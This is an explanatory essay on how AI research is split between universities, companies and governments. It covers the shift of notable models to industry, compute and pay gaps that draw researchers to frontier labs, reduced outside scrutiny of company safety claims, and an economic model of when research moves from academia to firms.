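# The division of AI research between universities, companies and governments, and its effect on safety

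## Who does AI research, and what each group is rewarded for

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do tasks people use intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or writing a program. Universities train the researchers and publish most of the papers, companies build most of the well-known systems, and governments fund research, buy AI products and regulate their use. A few companies now lead the field, which universities led until the 2010s.

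Most current AI research produces models, which are programs that acquire their abilities through training. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's numerical settings using large quantities of text, images or other data. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, and it usually comes from large clusters of specialised chips. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and forecasts of AGI depend on which one is used. Safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended.

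Whether the three groups can agree on safety measures and keep to them depends partly on what earns each of them money, standing or votes.

### From university laboratories to companies

AI began as a university subject, and in the United States the military largely funded it. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for much of the early work, including work at the laboratory that Stanford opened in 1963. According to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, academics invented nearly all of the field's core technologies. That is slightly overstated, since the convolutional network, a kind of program for reading images, took much of its modern shape around 1989 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The claim also supports the brief's argument for more public investment in university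 AI.

The most famous university result of the 2010s also used a convolutional network. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered one in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Their program, AlexNet, left the right label out of its top five guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. They trained it on two graphics cards sold for computer games.

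Companies noticed, and in 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, which consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever and had no product. In 2017 researchers at Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's large language models use. Anyone could use the published design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. Microsoft and Google both announced rival chatbots for their search engines within about three months, and from then on the leading companies competed for customers as well as for research results.

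### Counting notable models

The usual measure of who leads is a count of notable models. Epoch AI, a research group, lists models it judges state of the art, historically significant or highly cited, and Stanford HAI reports the totals by sector. Universities produced the most notable models each year until 2014. In 2023, companies produced 51, universities 15 and governments two, according to Stanford HAI's brief. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits companies with 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together produced 44% of the year's notable models.

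The direction of these figures is clear, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Epoch AI picks the models by hand and keeps adding old ones, so the totals for a past year change from one edition to the next. The 2026 edition charts 119 notable models for 2023, whereas the brief's figures for that year add up to 68. Joint projects between companies and universities, which the brief leaves out, may explain part of the gap. Either way, 51 and 87 can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The count of one university model for 2025 may also rise, since models can qualify through citations, which take years to build up.

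A larger limitation is that the list counts only models. It leaves out theorems, datasets, methods for testing models and studies showing that a popular safety technique fails, however important they are. It also leaves out models that a company uses internally and doesn't disclose. Companies lead in building AI systems, but universities publish most of the papers. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in English for 2024. Among those it could trace to an institution, universities wrote 68.1%, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%. Governments come out slightly ahead of companies partly because of China, where they write about a quarter of the papers. Volume is a poor guide to quality, but companies also contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 of the 2022 set.

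### What academics are after

The classic description of the academic reward system is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the sociologist Robert Merton set out four norms that he took to bind scientists. Under universalism, they must judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Under "communism", which Merton meant in a nontechnical sense, findings are the common property of the community. Under disinterestedness, scientists must not let private interest distort results. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and thought it more plausible that cheating rarely benefits them because expert colleagues check their work. Under organised scepticism, scientists must suspend judgement until the evidence is in.

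Common ownership of discoveries is the biggest difference between universities and companies. A discoverer gives up almost every right over the discovery except recognition. Boyle has a gas law named after him, but he could not charge anyone for using it. Recognition depends on publication, so a scientist who keeps a result secret gives up the only reward. We should therefore expect bitter quarrels over who came first, such as Newton's with Leibniz over calculus. Merton gave Henry Cavendish as an exception, because he left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired Cavendish's genius but thought him rather selfish.

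In *Toward a New Economics of Science*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994) explained this system by combining Merton's sociology with the economics of information. David (2003) set out the reasoning more plainly in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*. A university can see whether a researcher gives her lectures, but not how hard or how well she thinks, so it has to reward results. Unlike a second ton of coal, which is worth about as much as the first, a second paper reporting the same finding adds little beyond confirmation. The university therefore rewards priority, or being first, which researchers establish by publishing.

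If researchers were rewarded only for being first to a discovery, most would get nothing for years of risky work. Universities reduce this risk by paying academics a fixed salary, usually tied to teaching. Promotion, prizes, grants and the esteem of colleagues come on top of that and depend on research results. Because colleagues judge which findings matter, academics also have a reason to choose problems whose solutions will help other researchers, whether or not they would help a customer.

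Economists call this arrangement open science. Researchers gain reputation by publishing results that others may check and use. But rewarding whoever publishes first also produces some secrecy, even without commercial ties, because a scientist with a partial result may withhold it for fear that a rival will use it to reach the main result first. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of academic scientists, found support for the concern that secrecy among them was increasing, and attributed the increase to both commercial ties and stronger scientific competition.

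### What companies are after

Research helps a company to the extent that it increases revenue or strengthens the company's position against competitors. But knowledge is hard to sell. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Buyers also want to know what an idea is before paying for it, and once they know, they no longer need to buy it. Appropriability is economists' term for the degree to which whoever pays for research can keep the profit from it. When appropriability is low, a market left to itself will pay for too little research.

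One remedy is for the public to pay researchers and require them to share what they find. Another is to let the finder exclude everyone else through patents, copyright or secrecy. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, call the shared arrangement Science and the exclusive one Technology. They capitalise both words to show that the two differ as institutions, though they may well produce the same kind of knowledge by the same methods. Researchers in Science treat a finding as something for everyone to consume, while those in Technology treat it as capital and would give up part of the return to competitors by disclosing it.

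Findings also get less checking under the exclusive arrangement. When a scientist publishes, rivals look for mistakes, and the findings that survive are more reliable. Barba Navaretti and colleagues observe that a company seeking to profit from a discovery has less need of this checking, provided the discovery works well enough to earn money. The same applies to claims that a model is safe. Open science produces outside scrutiny as a by-product of how it rewards researchers, whereas a company has to arrange and pay for that scrutiny deliberately.

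Companies still publish research, often for sound commercial reasons. According to David, a firm that takes part in open science can follow the frontier, learn early about promising work, understand its rivals' methods better and recruit young scientists who care about their reputations. Some firms publish an invention simply to stop anyone else from patenting it. These motives make Google's decision to publish the transformer easy to understand, although which of them counted for most is a guess. David argues that companies will support some open research, but less than society would benefit from, and that commercial pressure can shift the money toward existing products at any time. If he is right, we would expect a company to publish freely while a line of research is far from the market and to become more guarded as it turns into a product.

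Barba Navaretti and colleagues give three reasons for a society to want both the commercial arrangement and the academic one. First, research teams competing for the same rewards tend to choose similar projects, so having two sets of rewards leads to a wider range of projects. Second, a fixed salary works best if the research is very risky or the researcher is very averse to risk; otherwise, it is better to let the researcher keep almost all of what the result is worth. Third, no company would pay for knowledge that is too hard to keep exclusive, and some other knowledge is so easy to keep secret that asking its owner to disclose it would achieve nothing. David adds that companies depend on universities for trained people, who bring craft knowledge that isn't written down in papers.

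How much of each to have is a harder question. In 1994, before universities had to compete with Google for machine-learning researchers, Dasgupta and David concluded that no economic force automatically keeps the two in a productive balance. They warned that careless institutional experiments could be expensive in the long run.

### What officials are after

This scheme sorts research by what happens to the findings, so governments do not form a third category. Taxpayers fund both agricultural stations and military laboratories, but a station that publishes its results belongs to Science, while a laboratory that keeps its results secret belongs to Technology.

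The people who run governments have their own incentives. Ministers and legislators need votes, so they want economic growth that voters will notice and no disasters that voters will blame on them. Security officials gain from capabilities that rival states lack and suffer if a rival surprises them. Neither group needs to publish findings or own them. They can support open research when it brings prestige or prosperity and secret research when it brings an advantage, and the same government often does both at once.

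Rulers have long paid for science on such grounds. Merton mentions Charles II, who chartered the Royal Society, and Louis XIV, in whose reign the French academy began. He also describes how national loyalty can overwhelm scientific norms. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a wartime manifesto, and scientists on both sides soon accused their enemies of bias and incompetence. This is a reason for caution about expecting researchers in rival countries to cooperate on AI safety because they share a scientific culture.

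Governments also have more direct stakes in AI companies. Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's reporting on the 2026 AI Index. A state that invests this much in companies it also regulates has reasons both to restrain them and to want them to succeed.

### People with two employers, and a common picture

Many researchers belong to two of these groups at once. Hinton worked part-time for Google for about ten years after the 2013 purchase and kept his connection with Toronto. Yann LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory while remaining a professor at New York University. The transformer paper, usually described as Google's, lists the University of Toronto as the affiliation of one of its eight authors. Academics sit on government advisory committees, and officials move to companies and back. It is therefore safer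 to think of the three groups as sets of rewards than as sets of people. A professor with a company post wants to publish first, but the company may prefer that she not publish.

The overlap makes it hard to divide the work into theory from universities and applications from companies. The landmark results do not fit that division well, since AlexNet, a working image recogniser, came from a university, and the transformer, a general design with uses far beyond the translation task on which it was tested, came from a company. As early as 1985, in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David criticised attempts to separate science from technology by how general, abstract or practical the knowledge is, or by who pays for it.

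Two landmark papers, AlexNet and the transformer, are weak evidence about a field that publishes a quarter of a million papers a year. They could be exceptions, and the rewards could still push most academics toward theory and most company researchers toward applications. Totals of models and papers by sector cannot settle this, because they do not record what the work was about. Settling it requires comparing the questions that university and company researchers choose to study.

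## How computing power and pay move research into companies

Each generation of the most capable AI models takes more compute to train, and hardly anyone except large companies can pay for it. Researchers who want to study these models therefore move to those companies, usually for much higher pay as well. Universities lose teachers and people who could check the companies' claims. The companies sell what their new staff build and spend the income on more compute, which attracts more researchers.

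### The price of a frontier experiment

In 2012 the AlexNet team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a model trained on two gaming graphics cards. Since the early 2010s, the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months, or risen sixteenfold every two years, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, the same money buys about twice as much computing after two years. A laboratory that wanted to keep up would therefore have had to increase its spending on compute roughly eightfold every two years.

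Universities have not kept up with companies in building the models that use the most computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for computing power among models of their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built about 81%. That year, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Companies working alone built 16 of them, and universities working alone built one.

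The gap was smaller in everyday research than for the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware behind 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with company members used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and around 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Many of the others used much the same machines as university groups, so a researcher who wasn't working on the largest models might hardly have noticed the gap.

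AI research has moved into companies mostly because they have more money. In 2021 US government agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The two figures can't be compared directly as research spending, because the second covers the whole world and much of it went on products. Even so, the split is very different in drug research, where companies have paid for about half in recent decades and governments and non-profit bodies have paid for the rest.

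Training a large model takes specialist engineers as well as chips. The model is spread across thousands of processors, some of which fail during training, and the engineers have to keep the run going. Doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams, while several of the leading company laboratories belong to firms that rent out computing, such as Google and Microsoft, and can draw on those firms' data centres and staff.

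Some abilities seem to appear only once a model is large enough, and some faults, such as a tendency to produce abusive text, can get worse with size. A researcher who can train only small models may therefore never see the behaviour she wants to explain.

### Who moves, and what happens to their work

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on researchers' careers. It matches published researchers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings, and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counts people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or an adjacent topic than in any other field. Earlier work relied mostly on surveys or on the affiliations printed on papers, and printed affiliations don't show where researchers go if they leave and stop publishing.

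The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Akcigit and colleagues count about 3,800 AI researchers at universities in the early 2000s and 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500. "Industry" here includes every employer except higher education institutions and a few kinds of training school. Hospitals are therefore included, and researchers over 45 who left universities tended to go into health care.

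Pay in industry and academia diverged mainly among the top earners. In 2001, an AI researcher had to earn about $595,000 to be in the best-paid 1% in industry, compared with $301,000 in academia. By 2021 the thresholds were $1.94 million and $392,000 (all figures are in 2015 dollars). The gap between them had grown about fivefold, to $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists of all kinds grew by only 75%. The industry figures omit unexercised stock options and capital gains, so they are probably too low.

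Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, but that figure probably overstates how much individual academics lost. The field's growth brought in many doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose low pay lowers the average, while average faculty pay across all subjects hardly changed. At the other extreme, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). He had co-founded a start-up, so his offer is a poor guide to what a typical professor could get.

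Many researchers never begin an academic career. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology article, gives the Stanford AI Index's figures for new PhDs. In 2011 about 41% went to companies and 42% stayed in academia. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%.

Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of university AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the 2020s. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones, and about 70% of those who left remained in industry over the following five years. After 2017, when the transformer paper was published, young researchers moved more often to firms that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees, while moves to other firms stayed flat. The timing is consistent with the idea that the transformer favoured companies with ample data and compute, but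 it doesn't show that the transformer caused the shift. OpenAI and Anthropic are both too young to count among these older firms, so the pattern may have changed since.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers of similar age, in the same field and year, who moved from one university to another. Three years after a lasting move to industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtained 530% more patents. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63%, compared with 23% for scientists in general.

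The increase in patents is small in absolute terms. Before they left, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applied to those averages, the changes come to about 1.4 fewer papers a year and one extra patent every three years. The patent estimate is also imprecise, since the paper's margin of error runs from about twice as many patents to about 18 times as many. Much of the researchers' work in their new jobs was presumably neither published nor patented.

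The fall in papers could be much larger or smaller than 65% for a professor who joins a frontier laboratory now. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the comparison covers moves made between 2004 and 2018, when many company laboratories still published freely. The movers were also already publishing less than the researchers who stayed in academia, who averaged 3.39 papers a year, and someone who has tired of writing papers may want a company job for that reason. But output in the two groups followed similar trends before the move, so changing employer probably caused much of the fall.

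### The departures of 2026

Reports of professors leaving universities multiplied in 2026. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), and the true number is probably higher. They include economists, physicists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in his field and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026).

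*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists more professors who joined AI companies. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave.

Jain's arrangement is common, and it makes the reports hard to interpret. Stanford gives tenured professors up to two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University. Newspapers are likely to describe a professor's leave as a departure whether she later returns with experience that no university could have given her or never comes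 back.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expects most colleagues who have gone to AI laboratories on leave to stay there. He said that, with industry's resources available, he would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have hardly any equipment. Akcigit and colleagues' finding that about 70% of leavers remained in industry is consistent with his expectation, although it covers people at all career stages who had changed their main employer. Anyone who left Stanford in 2026 under the two-year rule will have to decide by 2028 whether to return.

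Eighty professors is also a small number next to the roughly 12,000 university AI researchers in 2020. Journalists name the well-known professors who leave, and a list of names gives no rate to compare with the earlier 3.4%. Gonzalez says that departures from faculties rose sharply this year, and he may be right, but that is one person's impression. Still, the professors on the list are senior people whose reputations attract students and grants, so a university may lose more with each of them than the headcount suggests.

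It is hard to say whether pay or compute attracts more researchers, because the same companies offer both. Gonzalez cites equipment. Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because she wanted the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿. Such needs are real, since even a well-paid researcher can't run the experiments without chips, but people may also be more willing to give these reasons in public than to mention salary.

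Companies used to share people with universities more openly. When Google bought Hinton's company in 2013, it also gave his Toronto research group $600,000, according to 이's Korean newspaper article *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. A year later, DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford spin-off companies. Three of them were professors who kept their university posts, and DeepMind also funded research at Oxford.

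Fortune (2025) found that some professors had seen no change in how often companies and universities agree to joint posts, while others, including one at New York University, thought the practice had declined. It was growing until at least 2021. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% before, though their records miss most consulting.

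### What universities lose

The most immediate loss is teaching. De Agostini mentions courses cancelled because no one was available to teach them, and fewer chances for students to work with leading researchers. Having fewer such chances could do more lasting damage than the cancelled courses, because a professor supervises many doctoral students over a career, some of whom would have become professors themselves. People outside the university also lose out. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded model that anyone may download. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that the departures will weaken Western open models against Chinese ones.

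Stanford's business school disputes that departures are harmful, and its head of communications said that ties with industry complement the school's mission. Its dean, Sarah Soule, admits to worrying, but adds that the laboratories still can't match academics' freedom to work on a problem for years without pressure for commercial results.

A less visible effect is that outsiders are less able to check companies' results. They can check a result by repeating the experiment or testing the finished model. Repeating the experiment is out of the question when one training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Testing is cheaper, but it requires access to the model and experts who don't work for the company that built it. Besiroglu and colleagues expect universities to do less of the evaluation and scrutiny of large models as the divide in computing power grows, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We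 Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns of a wider loss of the expertise needed to govern AI.

Both are predictions, and it would be difficult to count the errors that went unnoticed because researchers changed jobs. The argument rests mainly on incentives. Open science relies on rivals to find errors, and few rivals still have the resources to look for them.

### The queue inside Google

A researcher who joins a company for its compute may still have to wait for it. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times ran in May 2026, described how AI researchers at Google, one of the best-equipped companies in the world, compete for chips with its search business and its cloud customers. "Every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, referring to the chips Google designs.

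While working in Google's AI laboratory, Andrew Dai noticed that neither Gemini, the company's main model, nor rival models could tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He thought the problem was worth solving but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left to found a start-up. Dai said that researchers who want more chips now tend to pick short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. He also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up on their work.

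Google Brain, a laboratory known for letting researchers pursue their own ideas, used to give each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, where senior managers made more of the decisions. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it runs short whenever a large model is in training.

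Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that people who join the big training run get compute and promotion, while those who don't may get no chips at all. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by 爱范儿, Google has moved most of the original AlphaFold researchers to other work over the past year. AlphaFold is Google's Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins. John Jumper, who shared the prize, worked for a time on a team improving Gemini's coding before he left for Anthropic. Google replied that its science team had widened its work without changing direction.

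Most of the people who spoke to Bloomberg by name had left Google to start companies, and founders have an interest in saying that large firms don't consider good ideas. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing current users' needs against long-term research. The complaints are still plausible, because any company without enough chips for all its projects would do what they describe. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has called the company "compute constrained" in the near term.

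Leaving large companies has helped some researchers get more computing power. Anna Goldie said that DeepMind offered her more to stay, and that her start-up, which has raised $335 million, now has about as much as DeepMind offered. But investors expect a product in return. A researcher whose idea won't improve Gemini or make money for a start-up may be no better off than at a university.

### Public computing

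One remedy is for governments to provide compute. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend this, provided the compute is used for research that companies are likely to neglect, such as explaining how large models work, making them safer, or building models for neglected diseases.

The main American attempt to give researchers more computing power is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since 2024. Researchers apply for time on computers and cloud services contributed by federal agencies and companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre for the resource, reportedly at up to $35 million over five years. This funding covers coordinating the contributors, managing the application portal and helping users, but not buying chips.

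Spread evenly, the $35 million comes to $7 million a year. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was about $91 billion, so it spent $7 million about every 40 minutes. However, the centre is an office rather than a data centre, and much of what Alphabet builds serves search users and cloud customers. A federal task force's 2023 proposal of $2.6 billion over six years for the entire resource is a better comparison. That would be about $430 million a year, which Alphabet spends in less than two days.

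Academics could never realistically match a company's spending, so a more useful test is whether they get enough compute for the work they want to do. In Canada, which has provided a national computing service for about a decade, they have not had enough. Academic demand there for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, rose 25-fold from 2013, and by the early 2020s the service could meet only about a fifth of it. More chips would also not close the pay gap. The American centre's $7 million a year would cover the pay of fewer than four researchers at $1.94 million each, the figure Akcigit and colleagues found at the top of industry.

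Some academics would reply that this concern about computing power is exaggerated. Besiroglu and colleagues themselves point out that academic research is more varied than company research and does not always need much computing. Proofs and good tests of other people's models need hardly any. Without training a large model of their own, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Even the transformer took little computing power to invent. Google's researchers trained the larger version in their 2017 paper on eight graphics processors in three and a half days, which a well-funded university group could have managed.

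Academics can also build on models that companies release. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Those researchers avoided the cost of training such a model from scratch, but they depended on Google's decision to release it.

The reply is right about a good deal of research, including some of the most important. It is weakest for questions about how the largest models acquire their abilities and faults, because answering them can require training several such models and changing one thing each time. A modest public computer would help a university group study an existing model, but the group would still need a company's machines to repeat a frontier training run.

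## Why companies and universities choose different research questions

A researcher's employer influences what she studies, even when she has all the computing power she wants. Economists have two main explanations for why companies and universities choose different questions. The older one is based on who can profit from a finding, and the newer one on who has the right to choose the next experiment.

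### Findings that rivals can use

Google paid for the invention of the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Decades earlier, the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why companies underinvest in such research. A company considering a project compares the cost with its own expected profit and ignores what its rivals and the public would gain. For example, a project might cost $10 million and produce a result worth $30 million to society as a whole, but earn the company only $6 million because competitors would copy it. The company will turn the project down, although society would have gained $20 million after costs.

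Appropriability, or how much of the profit the funder can keep, tends to be lowest for basic research, because nobody can foresee which inventions a basic finding will make possible. As 爱范儿 points out, number theory was long considered the least practical part of mathematics but later became the foundation of modern cryptography. Nelson therefore expected companies with many lines of business to do more basic research, since they can use more of what it finds. Bell Labs fits this well, since its owner, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone system. The laboratory employed about 1,200 people with doctorates at its height and produced work that won at least ten Nobel prizes. Google also fits, since it has a search engine, a cloud business and a phone system to improve.

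Nelson later revisited the argument in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*. He still thought that basic findings should be public, but conceded that researchers had patented some of them. If a company can patent an early finding, the difficulty of profiting from it is no longer a reason to avoid that research.

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) argues that low appropriability shows that someone should subsidise basic research, but not that universities should do it, because a government could pay companies instead. Companies carried out more than 22% of American basic research between 1993 and 1997, according to a National Science Foundation survey cited in the paper.

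### Freedom against focus

One explanation is that scientists like to choose their work and will accept lower pay to do so. In this model, a line of research is a chain of stages, and scientists must complete every stage before anyone can sell the final product, which is worth V.

At each stage, a scientist studies the idea and finds that she prefers one of two strategies. The practical strategy moves the idea to the next stage with probability p. The alternative strategy may be more interesting, but it can't advance this line of research. Neither she nor her employer knows in advance which she will prefer, and the probability that she will prefer the practical one is α.

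A university promises to let a scientist choose her research strategy, so she will work there for R, the amount she could earn in another profession. A company can't credibly make the same promise, because once its managers see which strategy is profitable, they will order her to follow it. She would want an extra z to do work she likes less, and the probability that the company will assign her such work is 1 − α, so it must pay her R + (1 − α)z.

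If one scientist works on the last stage, the university's expected gain is αpV − R, and the company's is pV − R − (1 − α)z. The company does better, and so should take over, when the expected value of practical work (pV) is greater than the money a scientist would want to do work she wouldn't choose herself (z).

At earlier stages, success earns only the chance to attempt the next stage. Aghion and colleagues call the value of that chance Π. It is smaller the further a stage is from the market, so the condition for company control, pΠ > z, is harder to meet early on. The best time to hand research over to a company is the first stage at which the condition holds.

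Suppose a product worth $2 million is two stages of research away. Let p and α both be one half, R be $100,000 and z be $500,000. A university then pays a scientist $100,000 per stage, and a company pays $350,000. The calculation starts with the second stage and works backward. At the company, the chance of success is one in two, so the expected gain is $1 million minus wages, or $650,000. At the university, the scientist follows the practical strategy only half the time, so the chance of success is one in four. The expected gain there is $400,000 after wages, so the second stage should be done at the company.

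Completing the first stage is therefore worth $650,000. A company would have a 50% chance of completing it, for an expected value of $325,000, and would lose $25,000 on average after paying its scientist. A university would have a 25% chance, for an expected value of $162,500, and would gain $62,500 on average after paying its scientist. If the university ran both stages, it would only break even, and a company that had to run both would not start. The project makes money only if the university does the first stage and the company does the second.

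Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never worth directing scientists in early stages and setting them free in later ones, even if some late stages are much less likely to succeed than early ones. This is because a late stage with poor prospects also makes the stages before it less valuable. They also show that a company can't profitably run a long enough chain of stages by itself, because the chance of reaching the product falls toward zero while the company must still pay wages for the early stages.

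Companies may still take over an idea too soon. In the paper's eight-stage example, employers can hire as many scientists as they like, and academic research costs nothing. Under the best plan, universities carry out the first three stages, and the line of research has a 7.8% chance of succeeding. If universities sell the idea as soon as any company will pay anything for it, companies take over after one stage and the chance falls to 4.4%. The company has to pay its scientists, so it hires only about two for the second stage.

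AI companies more often hire a scientist than buy her patent. Hiring her may also hold back an unfinished idea if she has to drop it for more urgent work. But others can still work on an idea she has already published, so hiring her does less damage than the exclusive sale in the model.

### When early work is expensive

The model includes only wages, but AI research often needs a lot of computing too. Suppose each stage in the two-stage example also takes $100,000 of compute, whoever does the work. The gains below assume that the company runs the second stage if someone completes the first.

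| | University's expected gain | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, wages only | $62,500 | −$25,000 |
| Second stage, wages only | $400,000 | $650,000 |
| First stage, wages and compute | −$62,500 | −$175,000 |
| Second stage, wages and compute | $300,000 | $550,000 |

The second stage is still worth doing, but neither the company nor the university can now afford the first. Computing costs the same for both, but the university gets less for its money. Half the time, its scientists spend the computing budget on work that does not advance the line of research.

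In the original model, a university can sustain a line of research that is too early for any company only if αz exceeds R. Adding a computing cost c at every stage raises that threshold to R + c. In this example, the limit on c is $150,000 per stage. Above that limit, a company would gain more than a university from any stage the university could run without a loss. A training run costing tens of millions of dollars is far above any plausible limit, while a proof or a small experiment is far below it. We therefore expect universities to keep the cheap early-stage questions and lose the expensive ones to companies, including some that are many years from a product.

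That conclusion changes if the alternative strategy sometimes opens valuable new lines of research, as it can in a second version of Aghion and colleagues' model. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of opening a line worth $1 million. University scientists follow it half the time, so it adds $100,000 to the expected value of the first stage and turns the university's loss of $62,500 into a gain of $37,500. A company wouldn't receive this gain, because it keeps its scientists on the practical strategy. Aghion and colleagues also assume that the new lines begin too far from the market to be profitable at company wages.

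If universities fund expensive early research, most of the justification has to come from unplanned discoveries, which are difficult to include in a budget request.

It is less clear how well the model's assumptions fit AI. Aghion and colleagues rely on Scott Stern's study of biologists with new PhDs and several job offers, which found that jobs promising freedom to choose projects or encouragement to publish paid roughly 20–30% less. For AI researchers, the pay threshold for the top 1% is about $1.5 million a year higher in industry than in academia, far more than lost freedom alone could explain. The model also assumes an endless supply of scientists, whereas AI companies bid against one another for a few people. Paying so much for a researcher's time gives a company an even stronger reason to direct their work.

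The paper also covers companies that give scientists some freedom, such as 3M and Google, which reportedly let certain employees spend one day a week on their own research. Managers have to spend time learning about a project before they can direct it, and they have more reason to do so as the project becomes more valuable. Companies should therefore give scientists less freedom as research gets closer to market. Google did something like this when it took more central control of Google Brain's chips after ChatGPT's success.

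### Measured differences in topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested whether companies study a narrower set of questions in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on the main website where AI researchers share work before peer review. They picked out the AI papers by subject label and vocabulary, and used a separate database to identify the authors' employers. A program then grouped words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into 750 topics. The team discarded almost 200 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret.

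The study uses three measures of diversity. The first, balance, measures how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The second, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, measures how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each one has, so an unusual approach counts in full even if only a few papers use it. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the evenness of the spread with the differences between topics.

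Klinger and colleagues concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years and that research involving companies tended to be less diverse than purely academic work. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which trains large layered networks on large amounts of data. They did relatively little work on other AI methods, on AI's ethical and social implications, or on applications in fields such as health. Companies may, as expected, concentrate on work close to their products. A simpler explanation is that they have more computers and choose work that uses them.

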